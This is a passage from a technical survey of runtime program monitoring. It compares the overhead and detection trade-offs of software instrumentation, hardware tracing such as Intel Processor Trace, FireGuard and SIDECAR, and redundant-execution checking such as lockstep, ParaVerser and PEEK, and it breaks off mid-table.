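The model covers one program and its monitor cores. But many servers consist of thousands of small processes that start, exchange messages and end, so a designer also has to decide how many monitors to run. *Runtime Instrumentation for Reactive Components (Extended Version)* (Aceto, Attard and colleagues, 2024) compared three arrangements in Erlang. In the first, every process did its own checking. In the second, all events went to one central monitor. The third used a system called RIARC, which creates separate monitors as new processes start and removes them when they are no longer needed.

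The test system had a master process that handed out work to as many as 100,000 workers, producing about 40 million events. Aceto and colleagues first measured the overhead of recording alone and then added a check that took about 5 microseconds per event. Recording accounted for most of the overhead.

The central monitor couldn't keep up with events and crashed the system at about 70,000 workers under a steady load. At full load, 40 million checks at 5 microseconds each would take 200 seconds, while the master created all its workers within 100 seconds. Erlang lets a process's message queue keep growing, so the workers didn't have to wait as they would with a fixed buffer, and the unread events used up the machine's memory.

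In a second experiment on a faster machine, Aceto and colleagues compared many short-lived workers with a few long-lived ones. Both versions produced about 200 million events. The table gives the increase in average response time over the unmonitored system.

| Workers | Load | In-line monitors | Separate monitors (RIARC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 short-lived | Steady | 4% | 95% |
| 500,000 short-lived | Sudden burst | 55% | 97% |
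| 5,000 long-lived | Steady | 246% | 194% |
| 5,000 long-lived | Sudden burst | 193% | 190% |

In-line monitors are the better choice when workers are short-lived, because RIARC has to rearrange its monitors each time a worker starts or ends. With long-lived workers, RIARC rearranges them less often, while in-line checks still pause a worker at every event. The separate monitors also need spare processor capacity. They raised processor use by 50% to 123%, compared with at most 4% for in-line monitors.

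*On Monitoring Asynchronous Components, Asynchronously* (2020), an earlier preprint without named authors, reports similar experiments and shows how percentages can mislead. With 10,000 workers and a burst of work, one form of separate monitoring increased response time by 860%, compared with 20% for in-line monitoring, but the difference was about 11 milliseconds, which few users of a website would notice.

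The two studies' results differ on central monitors. In the preprint, a central monitor slowed responses less than separate ones did, even with 100,000 workers. The slower check in the later study may explain the crashes, but it doesn't fully explain the difference, because Aceto and colleagues found that central recording had the highest overhead even before they added checks. Their study is the better guide because it measures recording and checking separately.

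Separate monitors can also receive events in the wrong order. Aceto and colleagues call a record *sound* if it contains every event a process has produced so far, in the order in which they happened. If a customer logs in and then makes a transaction, but the monitor receives the transaction first, it would report a violation of the login rule even though the program behaved correctly. RIARC prevents this by passing events between monitors until each event reaches the right monitor in the right order, which accounts for part of the extra response time in the table.

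### What current tools cost

Recent measurements of the overhead range from a few percent to several-fold. One of the higher figures comes from gcov, a tool that counts how often each part of a program runs. Weiss, Schulz and Wittner (2026), in *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software*, used it on the database SQLite and found that it increased running time by 147% and code size by 62.5%. Weiss and Schulz work for a company that sells a competing hardware recording method, but they present the figure as a single example and acknowledge that the overhead is close to zero on some programs.

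*From Specs to Apps* (2026) describes code added to the messaging app Signal Desktop to record events from when a user submits a message until its encrypted version is ready to send. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) covers AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps. Its timing test used an agent with a single trivial step and a monitor that did no real checking, so the result is the overhead of the monitoring framework alone. *DFIT* (2026) reports averages for specialised AI chips from Cerebras, SambaNova and Google at three levels of recording.

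| Source | What the system records | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | How often each part of SQLite runs | 2.47 |
| *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* | One agent step, without a monitor | 4.1 |
| *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* | The same step, with one monitor | 6.0 |
| *From Specs to Apps* | Sending a message in Signal Desktop | 1.11 |
| *DFIT* | Labels that identify each part of the computation | 1.04 |
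| *DFIT* | The beginning and end of the program | 1.08 |
| *DFIT* | Full record | 1.14 |

These slowdowns depend heavily on how much work the program does between events. The agent framework has one of the highest slowdowns, but it adds only 1.1 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 0.22. If the step included a two-second wait for a language model to reply, the same delay would lengthen it by less than 0.1%. *TALP-Pages* (2025) compared tools that measure the performance of parallel programs. Every tool had a very high overhead when a program divided its work into very small pieces, because recording each piece took a long time compared with running it.

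Kieker's developers have tracked its overhead since 2015 with a benchmark that separates the time spent on instrumentation, on measurement and on converting events into a form that can be stored. Kieker leaves the last step to a separate thread, so the program can continue as soon as it has queued an event. Yang and colleagues give this as one reason why Kieker has lower overhead than OpenTelemetry and inspectIT, although the comparison relies on the Kieker team's own benchmark.

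### Recording or checking less

If recording every event takes too many resources, a designer can record only some kinds of event, which is called selective recording. This can greatly reduce overhead, as the three levels of *DFIT* suggest, but it can also hide whole classes of error. If the bank recorded only withdrawals above $1,000, the monitor would never find the mistake in the $80 withdrawal, however often it happened. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* recommends giving each monitor a narrow view of the events, as long as it still contains the evidence the monitor's rule requires.

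Sampling checks only some events, but they can be of any kind. In Ha and colleagues' version, the program writes all its events to the buffer, and the monitor reads a short run from each chunk and skips the rest. If the monitor falls behind, the program overwrites old events instead of waiting. Recording an event still normally takes six instructions, so sampling reduces the time spent on checking and waiting but barely changes *r*. The program could record fewer events, but deciding which ones to skip would also take time.

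A sampling rate of 5% cut the overhead of call graphs and path profiling by an average of 55% compared with checking everything, and the estimated frequencies were within 3% of the true ones. Higher rates sometimes made the estimates worse because the monitor fell behind and the program overwrote large groups of unread events, which left the sample unrepresentative.

An error of 3% is low enough for finding out which functions a program uses most, but it is a poor guide to whether a monitor will catch a rare mistake. If the account server corrupts one balance, a monitor that checks 5% of events has a 5% chance of catching it. If the fault repeats, the chance of catching it at least once after *k* errors is 1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>, which reaches 51% after 14 errors and 90% after 45. These figures assume that the errors are spread out independently. If a faulty core makes all its mistakes in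 one short burst, they may all fall in a part of the buffer that the monitor skips.

### How recording changes what it observes

Extra instructions also change the program's timing, which is called the *probe effect*. Suppose two threads of the account server process withdrawals of $80 and $50 from the same account at almost the same time. Both read the old balance of $500. The first writes $420, then the second writes $450. The correct balance is $370, but the first withdrawal has been overwritten. This kind of bug, in which the result depends on the relative timing of the threads, is called a race condition.

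Suppose an engineer adds recording to find the bug. The extra instructions delay the second thread slightly, so it reads the balance after the first thread has written $420, subtracts $50 and writes the correct $370. The monitor finds no error, but the bug can return when the engineer removes the recording. The delay could also create a race that customers would never have encountered.

Weiss and colleagues also note that recording can push useful data out of the cache, make a program miss a deadline, or make it too large for a small device's memory. They argue that the unpredictability of these effects matters more than their average size. The overhead depends on the workload and on how the compiler arranges the code, so engineers can't simply subtract it to find how fast the program would run without recording.

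As a precaution, engineers can run the same tests on both versions and compare the results, although this can miss a race that rarely occurs. They can also leave recording on in the version customers use. They then test the same timing customers will get, but the program remains slower for as long as it is in service.

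## Recording in hardware

A core already holds the data a monitor might need. When it subtracts 80 from 500, it has both numbers, the result and the address of the instruction, and extra circuits can copy these out while the program runs unchanged. This avoids most of the slowdown and change in timing that instrumentation causes. But a core completes billions of instructions a second, and a monitor needs several instructions to examine each one, so hardware designers also have to make the record smaller.

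### Sosič's introspective computer

Dynascope was the software half of a larger plan, and its tracing slowed programs several hundredfold. Sosič (1992) argued in *The Many Faces of Introspection* that no purely software system could examine a program this closely in real time. The thesis therefore proposes an "introspective computer" with two processors. The executor runs the program, while the director runs the monitor and reads a stream of events from the executor.

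Each event takes six words, which hold a count of the instructions executed so far and the same details of the instruction and its result that Dynascope recorded. Some older machines offered part of this. The IBM 370, for example, could interrupt a program when it took a branch or changed a chosen memory location. Each interrupt stopped the program, whereas Sosič's executor keeps running while the director reads.

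A director no faster than the executor would soon fall behind if it had to check every event. Sosič quotes an earlier estimate that a practical monitor needs at least 10 to 15 times the processing power of the program it watches. The design avoids this with a filter like Dynascope's, built as a circuit between the two processors, that tests every event as fast as the executor produces it. The director sets the filter's conditions, which can combine tests with "and", "or" and "not". The bank's filter might pass on only the events that write to the table of balances. If the director needs 20 instructions to check an event, it can keep up as long as the filter removes at least 95% of events.

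A director can also catch some endless loops. If a program returns to exactly the same state without reading any input in between, it will repeat the same steps forever. A program can't easily apply this test to itself, because recording its past states changes its state. The test is slow to catch a loop in which a counter keeps rising, since no state repeats until the counter reaches its maximum and starts again.

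By the time the director finds a bad event, the executor has already run past it. To recover past states, the computer keeps a *history stream* of the values that the program has overwritten. The main difficulty is space. Saving the program counter, the changed address and the old value for every instruction would take 12 megabytes per million instructions, at 12 bytes each. Sosič saves only changes to main memory. About one instruction in ten makes such a change, and each change takes 8 bytes, so the history takes 0.8 megabytes per million instructions. The computer saves the registers separately at regular intervals. To reach a state between two of those points, it restores the state at the earlier point and runs the program forward.

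A *history cache* shrinks the stream further by keeping one old value per location in each interval. A loop that adds up an array changes the same two locations repeatedly, so it takes two entries however long the array is. A loop that fills an array with zeros changes every element once, so the cache saves almost nothing. On real programs running under Dynascope, the cache shrank the history by a factor of 2.5 to 25. Sosič chose the program with the factor of 2.5 as a bad case and expected most programs to be nearer 25. Recording still takes some time, because the processor has to read each old value before it writes the new one.

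*The Many Faces of Introspection* describes a working software version, but the hardware remained a design. The AI pioneer John McCarthy thought a clock interrupt was enough to let a program inspect itself, without a second processor.

### Log-based architectures

By 2006, manufacturers were putting several cores on one chip, so many computers already had an idle second processor. *Log-based architectures for general-purpose monitoring of deployed code*, from a joint project of Intel and Carnegie Mellon University, proposed hardware that logs one core's work and sends the log to an idle core. The project called its monitors "lifeguards". In the talk *Log-Based Architectures*, Mowry, one of the project's leaders, described a second purpose for the log, which resembles Sosič's history stream. The system would use the log to rewind a program and repair the damage.

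Chen, Kozuch and colleagues (2008), in *Flexible Hardware Acceleration for Instruction-Grain Program Monitoring*, describe an event's path from one core to the other:

1. When an instruction completes, a circuit makes a record of its location, its type, the registers it used and any memory address it touched. Waiting for completion leaves out instructions that the core started on a guess and then abandoned.
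2. A second circuit compresses the record to less than one byte on average.
3. The core collects 64 bytes of records and writes them to a buffer in a cache that both cores share.
4. On the monitor's core, hardware decompresses each record, looks up its type in a table and finds the matching *handler*, a short routine in the monitor.
5. The handler runs. Its last instruction fetches the next record and jumps straight to the next handler.

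The monitored program executes no extra instructions for ordinary events, compared with six for Ha and colleagues' software buffer. In the cost model, *r* falls almost to zero. Software still has to report a few rare events that the hardware can't recognise, such as a request for more memory.

The record contains addresses but no data values. A monitor could determine that the server had subtracted one register from another, but not that the result was 484. The project's monitors are for detecting bugs and attacks, and for that purpose the source and destination of data usually matter more than the values.

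#### The size of the log

Compression makes the scheme possible. On a core that completes 3 billion instructions a second, Sosič's six four-byte words per instruction would produce 72 gigabytes a second. Mowry reports that compression shrank the project's log by a factor of about ten, to less than one byte per instruction, so the uncompressed records must have taken up to about ten bytes each.

| Record | Bytes per instruction | Per second | Per hour |
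|---|---|---|---|
| Sosič's event | 24 | 72 GB | 259 TB |
| Log-based architecture, uncompressed | about 10 | 30 GB | 108 TB |
| Log-based architecture, compressed | under 1 | under 3 GB | under 11 TB |

The compression relies on prediction. A program usually runs the next instruction in line or repeats a loop it has just run. If the circuits at both ends make the same prediction from past records, the sender only has to confirm when it was right and send details when it was wrong.

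Even the compressed log is too big to keep, so the monitor reads each record and discards it. The smallest buffer that Chen and colleagues considered is 64 kilobytes, which holds about 65,000 one-byte records, or 22 microseconds of work at 3 billion instructions a second. With ten-byte records, it would hold about 2 microseconds of work. The program has to wait when the buffer is full. It also waits at every request to the operating system until the monitor has read the rest of the log, so that an error can't spread to other programs.

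#### Reducing the monitor's work

Even with the log captured in hardware, programs in Chen and colleagues' tests ran 3.2 to 7.8 times slower, because the monitors needed many instructions for each event and the buffer kept filling up. These monitors store information about every byte of the program's memory, such as whether the program has reserved that byte or whether its contents came from the network. Chen and colleagues identified three tasks that took up much of the monitors' time and designed a circuit for each.

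One task is repeating the same check. If the server reads the same balance a thousand times, checking that the memory is reserved gives the same result each time until the server releases it. A small cache stores recent checks and discards repeats. The cache empties when the program reserves or releases memory. With room for 32 checks, it removed between 38% and 78% of the checking events, depending on the program and the monitor.

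A monitor that tracks data from the network also has to update its notes each time the program moves data into a register and out again. The new circuit stores the memory address that each register's contents came from, and usually sends the monitor an event only when the data are written back to memory. In a worked example of nine instructions, this cuts the number of events from seven to two. In the simulations, it removed 25% to 74% of the updates.

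However, the circuit can record only one source per register, so when an instruction combines two values, it treats the result as clean. If the $80 came from an untrusted message, the circuit would not flag the new balance. Chen and colleagues defend this design for attacks that overwrite memory, arguing that these rely almost entirely on direct copying. They reviewed the public security alerts for the first half of 2007 and found that every flaw of this kind in the open-source programs listed involved direct copying. They concede that an attacker might search for an exception.

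The monitor still has to find the right note. In one typical handler, five of the eight instructions only compute the location of the note for a given address. A new instruction replaces all five by looking up the location in a table of recently computed locations. It cut the total number of instructions that the monitors executed by 17% to 49%.

| What the monitor checks | Slowdown with the log alone | Slowdown with the added circuits |
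|---|---|---|
| Whether the program uses only memory it has reserved | 3.23 | 1.02 |
| Whether untrusted data can take control of the program | 3.36 | 1.36 |
| The same, with a trail showing how the data spread | 4.21 | 1.51 |
| Whether threads use locks consistently for shared data | 4.25 | 1.40 |
| Whether the program uses memory before giving it a value | 7.80 | 3.27 |

The last check is still slow because it needs all the events that the first two need, plus additional ones. The other checks have slowdowns of 1.02 to 1.51 times, compared with 10 to 100 times for software tools.

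That comparison somewhat overstates the hardware's advantage. Chen and colleagues took the range of 10 to 100 from earlier studies and did not run the software tools on the same machine. In *FRACTAL*, Ciraolo, Carpanedo and colleagues (2026) quote 4.3 to 22.2 for Valgrind, a widely used software tool. The log-based machine also existed only in a simulator. It had two simple cores that executed instructions in order, and it ran standard test programs on reduced inputs because simulation is slow. For the check on locks, both threads of each program shared a core. On the other hand, Chen and colleagues deliberately chose compute-intensive programs, which produce events quickly. The only program that spent most of its time waiting for memory had negligible overhead, and many everyday programs may be closer to that one.

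### What manufacturers shipped

No manufacturer has adopted the log-based design. The tracing hardware that has reached customers, Intel Processor Trace and CoreSight on Arm-designed processors, was developed for debugging.

Processor Trace keeps its record small by omitting anything a reader can work out from the program's machine code. Most instructions lead to the next one, so it records nothing for them. At a branch that can go two ways, it records one bit for the direction. When the program jumps to a computed address, Processor Trace records the address. Kleftogiorgos, Zielinski and colleagues report in *SIDECAR* that recording slows programs by less than 4%, while Ciraolo and colleagues report 1% to 5%.

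For the bad subtraction, the trace would show that the server reached the right line of code and stored a result, but it wouldn't contain the values 500, 80 or 484. A monitor could detect the error only if the wrong balance later made the program take a path that broke a rule. Processor Trace therefore suits detecting attacks that divert a program's path, but it is nearly useless against silent data corruption.

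The decoder also has to reconstruct what the hardware left out. Using an exact copy of the program, it starts at a known instruction, follows the machine code to the next branch, takes one bit from the trace to see which way the program went, and continues in order from there. It may need many instructions to use a bit that the hardware recorded with little extra work. GRIFFIN, a 2017 security monitor built on Processor Trace, needed six cores to check one thread of a program. If the system has fewer cores to spare, the program must stop and wait for the decoder.

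CoreSight can record more. Its trace units follow instructions and, on chips whose designers included the option, data accesses. Ciraolo and colleagues put the slowdown at about zero and describe the volume of data as extremely high. They also warn that chip makers may implement only part of CoreSight or leave it undocumented, that it is complicated to set up, and that each module limits how much data can pass through.

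Both systems can restrict tracing to chosen parts of a program, usually up to about four address ranges. To change the ranges, the monitor has to stop the trace, reconfigure it and start again, and it misses anything that happens in between. Intel, AMD and Arm also sell hardware that records one event in every *N* in more detail, with a slowdown of less than 1%. Like any sampling method, this will probably miss an error that happens only once.

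FRACTAL instead puts the recorder outside the core. When one part of a chip reads memory, the caches exchange messages to keep their copies of the data current. FRACTAL monitors these messages, so it doesn't depend on the core's internal design. The messages contain only physical memory addresses, which don't show which program made an access. FRACTAL therefore also monitors the core's address-table lookups and builds a reverse table that maps each physical address back to the address the program used.

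Ciraolo and colleagues built FRACTAL on a board that combines four Arm cores with programmable circuits, and report an overhead of about 8%. If a balance is already in a cache, the server can read it without sending any message, so FRACTAL does not detect the access. For a few chosen locations, FRACTAL can force the data out of the cache after every use so that it detects the next access.

### Letting the program choose its events

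SIDECAR uses a little-known feature of the same debugging hardware. Intel's PTWRITE instruction lets a program put a chosen value into the trace, even when branch recording is off. On Arm, a program does the same by writing to a special address. The hardware adds each value to a buffer that the program can't read or change afterwards, and a monitor on another core checks the values.

Kleftogiorgos and colleagues combine this with instrumentation. A modified compiler inserts a PTWRITE wherever the monitor needs data, so the programmer decides what goes into the record, and the monitor doesn't have to reconstruct the program's path. On Intel's faster cores, each write took about 7 processor cycles once a program had made more than 32 in a row. A write can carry 64 bits, so unless the account server packed its numbers together, it might need four writes, or about 28 cycles, to report an account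 number, old balance, amount and new balance.

They adapted three existing security checks, which normally run in line, and compared the adapted versions with the originals. They reported speeds relative to an unprotected program, and the table shows these speeds as slowdowns.

| What the check covers | Tested on | In line | With SIDECAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to addresses held in memory | Standard benchmarks | 1.03 | 1.10 |
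| Calls to addresses held in memory | Real applications | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Return addresses | Standard benchmarks | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Every memory access | Standard benchmarks | 2.0 | 6.6 |

SIDECAR was faster only for calls in real applications, such as the Apache web server and the Chromium browser. These programs often call functions in separately loaded libraries, and checking such a call in line takes 170 to 500 cycles. A PTWRITE instruction takes far fewer. Benchmarks mostly make calls that are quicker to check, so moving the check to a separate process saves less time. For memory accesses, the program wrote so many events that the hardware couldn't keep up and lost some of them.

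The monitor needs far less processing power than GRIFFIN's. Kleftogiorgos and colleagues estimate that checking calls and returns together takes about 20% of one core, against GRIFFIN's six cores, and call this a thirtyfold improvement. The 20% figure comes from geometric means, which give great weight to programs that produce hardly any events. The ordinary average of the same measurements is about 57% of a core, which makes the improvement roughly tenfold. For three of the 12 programs, the monitor for calls alone kept a core at least 97% busy. GRIFFIN slowed the monitored program by a factor of 1.16, less than the factor of 1.37 for Kleftogiorgos and colleagues' system.

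The lag was between 1.9 and 2.4 milliseconds, or about 10 million cycles on a core running at 5 billion cycles a second. It was probably partly because the monitor is normally notified of new events only when a page of the buffer has filled.

Some of the limits depend on the chip. Intel's smaller, energy-saving cores lost data after 64 writes in a row. On the Arm board, each write took longer as the program made more of them, so Kleftogiorgos and colleagues ran the rest of their tests on Intel's faster cores. They also tied each thread to one core, because every core has its own trace buffer.

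### Building the monitor into a working core

Work on log-based architectures had not shown whether a fast modern core could supply the events. Such a core executes instructions out of order and finishes several in the same cycle. In *FireGuard*, Jiang, Ainsworth and Jones (2025) point out that earlier work had relied on simulators or simple cores. When they tried to build a general monitoring system into an out-of-order core, they found bottlenecks at every stage.

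FireGuard uses BOOM, an open-source RISC-V core that can complete four instructions per cycle, and adds a small filter for each of the four. The filter looks up the instruction's code in a table, which shows whether any monitor uses that kind of instruction and which data to collect for it. If one does, FireGuard copies the data straight from the core's registers and queues before the core can overwrite them. This avoids extra storage inside the core, but another instruction that needs to read a register through the same connection has to wait a cycle. FireGuard then puts the collected data back in program order and distributes it among a group of small, simple *checker cores*, which run at half the main core's speed.

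FireGuard can copy the numbers an instruction worked with, so it could in principle give a monitor both 500 and 80 to check. Jiang and colleagues tested it only on security checks and performance counting.

When Jiang and colleagues ran a check on every memory access, the running time depended on the width of the filter. A filter that handled four instructions per cycle could always keep up, but one that handled two added 16% to the running time, and one that handled a single instruction added 34%. This bottleneck could not have appeared in the log-based simulations, because their cores completed at most one instruction per cycle.

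The next table gives the average slowdowns on a set of parallel programs. The software figures for memory accesses and return addresses come from Arm and Intel-type processors, because the tools don't run on RISC-V.

| What the check covers | Software | 4 checker cores | 12 checker cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return addresses | 1.08 | 1.02 | — |
| Every memory access | 1.92–2.64 | 1.39 | 1.06 |
| Use of memory after its release | 1.6 | 1.42 | 1.16 |

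With hardware recording, adding checker cores beyond the fourth still helped, unlike in the cost model's example of software recording. Recording added almost no overhead, so the main limit was how fast the monitors could work. A video encoder that reads and writes memory unusually often was still 59% slower with 12 checker cores. The check for released memory also adds work that the monitored program must do itself, however many checker cores there are. For return addresses, Jiang and colleagues replaced the checker cores with a circuit built for that one check, which eliminated the slowdown but can do nothing else.

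Jiang and colleagues measured the lag by injecting 50 to 100 simulated attacks into each program. FireGuard detected bad return addresses within 220 nanoseconds. For memory accesses, the median lag was under 200 nanoseconds, though a few cases took more than 2,000. SIDECAR's 2 milliseconds is about ten thousand times that median.

FireGuard has been designed as a circuit but not manufactured as a chip. Jiang and colleagues ran it on programmable hardware that emulates a 3.2-gigahertz core, and started Linux on it. From a detailed physical layout, they calculated that FireGuard with four checker cores would take up 26% as much area as the BOOM core. They expect a much smaller share on commercial chips, because a faster core needs more checker cores but is also far bigger. For three chips from Apple, Huawei and Intel, they estimate that one monitor for every core would add less than 1% to the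 total area. This estimate is rough because it relies on photographs of the chips and assumes that the number of checker cores needed grows in line with the main core's speed. It also covers only one kind of check at a time, although they argue that several would be practical.

### Why general monitoring hardware has not spread

Thirty-four years after Sosič's design, customers still can't buy a mainstream processor that sends a filtered record of every instruction to a monitor of their choice. Kleftogiorgos and colleagues attribute this to how extensively manufacturers would have to change their cores. FireGuard's history supports this explanation. Its filters have to read from the most crowded parts of the core within about a cycle of an instruction completing, and a mistake there would slow every program, including those that nobody monitors. Before 2025, a manufacturer would have had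 to take that risk with evidence only from simulations and prototypes with simple cores.

Programs with several threads are also hard to monitor. If two threads on different cores change the same balance, the monitor needs the order of the changes, but each core produces its own log. Chen and colleagues did not study this problem, and Kleftogiorgos and colleagues list later attempts that had difficulty with data shared between threads and with the time needed to synchronize the logs. Servers, which would benefit most from monitoring, nearly always run many threads.

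Manufacturers have instead added narrow features that each deal with one kind of attack. Arm's memory tagging checks for bad memory accesses, and Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) checks where calls and returns lead. These need far less circuitry, but Jiang and colleagues object that attackers can get past them by changing targets, and that a new defence takes years to reach customers. Such features can also go unused. CET requires a special instruction at the start of any function that a program calls through a stored address. If a single library lacks it, Linux turns CET off for the whole program, which would otherwise crash.

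Cost is probably a factor too, although none of these studies examines it. Every buyer would pay for extra circuits that only some would use. Debugging hardware was easier to justify because programmers were already asking for it. A log-based monitor also occupies a full core that could run another customer's program, so a data centre that monitored everything might need almost twice as many cores. FireGuard greatly reduces that expense because each of its checker cores is about one-eighteenth the size of the main core.

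## Checking by running the work again

Repeating a program's work and comparing the results catches almost any hardware error that changes a result, but a full second run doubles the computation, so designers have looked for ways to make the second run need less computation than the first.

### Lockstep

The established method is *lockstep*. Two identical cores run the same instructions on the same inputs at the same time, while a circuit compares their outputs at every clock cycle. If one core outputs a balance of 484 and the other 420, the circuit raises an error. Comparing two cores can't show which answer is right, so some systems use three and accept the majority answer. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Microarchitectural Hardware Fault Detection for Application-Specific Requirements* (Papadopoulos, Koziris and colleagues, 2024) names IBM's G5 and Tandem's NonStop as commercial machines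 that duplicated hardware to detect faults, and Arm's Cortex-R processors as a recent example.

Lockstep barely slows the program, but the second core takes up as much of the chip as the first and uses nearly as much energy. In simulations in *ParaVerser*, by Liao, Ainsworth and colleagues, an identical second core that repeated all of the first one's work raised energy use by 95%. In *MEEK*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2025) shrank a pair of lockstep cores until together they took up no more space than one full-sized core with four small checker cores. Programs ran 31% to 49% slower on the shrunken pair than on the full-sized core alone.

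Fast cores are especially hard to run in lockstep. Comparing every output at every cycle requires long wires between the cores, which can force a lower clock speed (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *PEEK*). Manufacturers therefore use lockstep mainly in small, simple processors, such as those that control parts of a car. Lockstep is also rigid, because the second core checks everything the first one does, including tasks that don't need checking, and can't break off to do something more urgent (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *FlexStep*).

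### Replaying the work in segments

In 2018, Ainsworth and Jones, who later worked on FireGuard, proposed a way to check the work afterwards on smaller cores. Their method has five steps:

1. The main core saves a copy of its registers and starts a *segment* of the program.
2. As it runs, hardware logs the address and value of every load from memory and every store to memory. It also logs results that a second run could not reproduce, such as a clock reading or a random number.
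3. The segment ends when the log is full, when an interrupt arrives, or after a fixed number of instructions, typically 5,000. The main core saves its registers again and goes straight on to the next segment.
4. A checker core loads the first set of saved registers and carries out the same instructions. At each load, it confirms the address and takes the value from the log instead of from memory. At each store, it compares its own address and value with the logged ones and leaves memory alone.
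5. After the same number of instructions, the checker core compares its registers with the second saved set.

Suppose the bad subtraction falls in segment 7. The main core loads 500 and 80, computes 484 and stores it, and all three values go into the log. A moment later, a checker core takes 500 and 80 from the log, computes 420 and reports an error because the result differs from the logged store of 484. If the main core had kept 484 in a register without storing it, the comparison at the end of the segment would have caught the error.

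A mismatch doesn't show which core made the mistake, because the checker core may be the faulty one. Liao and colleagues leave it to the operator to test the hardware and decide whether to replace a core.

### Why slow cores can keep up

The main core can't start segment 8 until it has finished segment 7, because segment 8 starts with the register and memory contents that segment 7 leaves. Once it has run both, the starting registers of each are on record. One checker core can then replay segment 7 while another replays segment 8, even if the original program could never have used two cores at once.

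If a checker core takes *s* times as long as the main core to run a segment, and *n* checker cores share the work, the slowdown is roughly the larger of 1 and *s*/*n*. Jiang and colleagues' measurements on a set of parallel programs fit this formula quite well. Two checker cores gave an average slowdown of 1.55, which implies that *s* is about 3.1. Four should therefore be enough, and with four the average slowdown fell to 1.04. The remaining slowdown came largely from one program that does many divisions, which are particularly slow on small cores. That program ran 22% slower, while every other program slowed by less than 5%. With six checker cores, the average slowdown was 1.003.

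The small checker cores also use less energy for the same work. A fast core spends much of its energy finding instructions it can start early, which speeds up a single stream of work. The checker cores don't need this because they get their speed from working in parallel.

The checks can finish in any order, so segment 8 can be replayed before the check on segment 7 has finished, even though segment 8 may have started from wrong values. A successful check shows that *if* a segment started in the right state, it also ended in the right state. Each segment starts in the state where the previous one ended. So if the program started correctly and every segment passes, it follows by mathematical induction that segment 1 ended correctly, segment 2 therefore started correctly, and so on to the end.

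If one segment fails, however, later segments can pass their checks with wrong results. Suppose the customer withdraws another $50 in segment 8, before the check on segment 7 has finished. The main core loads the wrong balance of $484, subtracts $50 and stores $434. The checker core takes $484 from the log, also gets $434 and passes the segment. The subtraction was correct, but the balance should be $370. After a failed check, the system has to treat everything that depended on the failed segment as unreliable, including work that passed its own check.

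### From simulation to a working chip

Ainsworth and Jones gave each main core 12 tiny checker cores. Their simulations showed a slowdown of about 1.02×, and they estimated that the checkers would add 24% to the main core's area. Later work found both figures too optimistic. With more realistic models of the cores and a faster main core, Liao and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.09× for 12 checkers. Sixteen checkers reduced the slowdown to 1.01× but added 35% to the area.

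Jiang and colleagues designed the circuits in full and ran them on programmable hardware. They found that about a quarter of the main core's area has room for only four checker cores, not the 12 estimated earlier. That estimate was based on comparing a simple RISC-V checker core with a larger Arm main core, and it left out the circuits that connect them. Four checker cores are enough for MEEK because Jiang and colleagues enlarged the parts that slowed the checkers, such as the division circuit. Four improved cores did as much checking as six standard ones.

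Moving the log between cores was another problem that did not appear in the early simulations. A fast core can complete several loads and stores in one cycle, but a standard connection carried only one packet per cycle and added 16.7% to the running time. Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a wider connection that can carry several packets per cycle. When they corrupted data on its way to the checkers, MEEK detected the errors in less than a microsecond on average, and in 2.7 microseconds at worst.

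ParaVerser checks work on a processor's idle cores instead of adding checker cores. Many processors already combine fast cores with small, energy-saving ones, and ParaVerser can use either kind. Each checker keeps the log in its own data cache, which it doesn't need for anything else during a replay, so the new circuits take only 1,064 bytes of storage per core. In simulations with four small checker cores, programs ran 4.3% slower and used 29% more energy. Running the small cores at full speed reduced the slowdown to 3.4% but raised the extra energy to 49%.

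Borrowing cores for checking can slow other work that could have used them. Liao and colleagues ran a set of graph-processing programs on a real chip and found that one fast core and two small ones together were 1.52 times as fast as the fast core alone. An operator who uses the small cores for checking gives up that speedup.

When no checker core is free, ParaVerser can either pause the program or let some of its work go unchecked. The second option slows the program by only about 1% and, with enough checker cores, still checks 94% to 98% of instructions on average. To test whether partial checking would find a permanently faulty core, Liao and colleagues simulated circuits with one output bit stuck at 0 or 1. For most programs, a single small checker core running at one-sixth of the main core's clock speed took at most 100 million instructions to find every fault that affected the results.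 Real defects are probably harder to find. A stuck bit can cause an error whenever the program uses the circuit, but Vavelidou and colleagues found that many defective servers fail only after particular sequences of instructions.

FlexStep is for systems with strict deadlines, such as cars and aircraft. Any core can check any other, the log can wait in a buffer until a checker is free, and an urgent task can interrupt a check. The operating system still has to leave enough time for the check before the deadline. For a task with a deadline of *D* milliseconds, FlexStep sets a deadline of *D*/2 for the original run and *D* for the check. If the task needs 2 milliseconds of work every 20, each run gets a window of 10 milliseconds, so the plan reserves 20% of one core for the original and 20% of another for the check. When two cores each repeat the task, the best deadline for the original run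 is earlier, at (√2 − 1)*D*, or about 0.41*D*, because a longer window for the checks saves capacity on two cores instead of one. The plan allows for the worst case, and in practice a check can begin soon after the original run does.

According to *PEEK*, these earlier designs check ordinary programs but not the operating system. The operating system used only about 5% of the computing time in PEEK's tests, but it handles memory errors and recovery and keeps programs separate from one another, so a mistake there can spread to everything else.

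Simply extending the older method to the operating system roughly doubled the running time, for two main reasons. First, copying the operating system's 347 control registers at every segment boundary, in addition to the 64 registers that ordinary programs use, overwhelmed the connection to the checker cores. PEEK copies only the control registers that have changed, and only the bits that carry information. More than 60% of them were never used in any of the test programs. Second, the standard routine for entering the operating system took more than 2,000 cycles each time and used about a third of the checkers' time. PEEK's hardware skips the routine and jumps straight to the start of the segment.

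The extension could also cause a deadlock. The operating system uses locks to prevent two cores from changing the same table at once. Suppose the main core holds a lock while it waits for space in the log. A checker core could free that space by finishing its replay, but it has hit a missing page of memory and needs the same lock to handle it. PEEK detects when all the checker cores are waiting for locks and the main core has stalled. It then makes the checkers stop waiting and finish their replays, which frees space in the log and lets the main core release the lock.

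PEEK with four checker cores slowed programs by 1.6% to 2.6% and detected most errors within 1 to 2 microseconds. Its designers injected between 50,000 and 100,000 faults for each program. More than 65% of the faults caused a mismatch that PEEK detected, about 30% had no effect, and fewer than 2% crashed the system before PEEK could report them. The speed and detection results come from emulation and simulation of this design. The designers have also had a smaller version manufactured as a chip, with a narrower main core and two checkers.

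| Design | Checker cores for each main core | Slowdown | Added hardware | Tested on |
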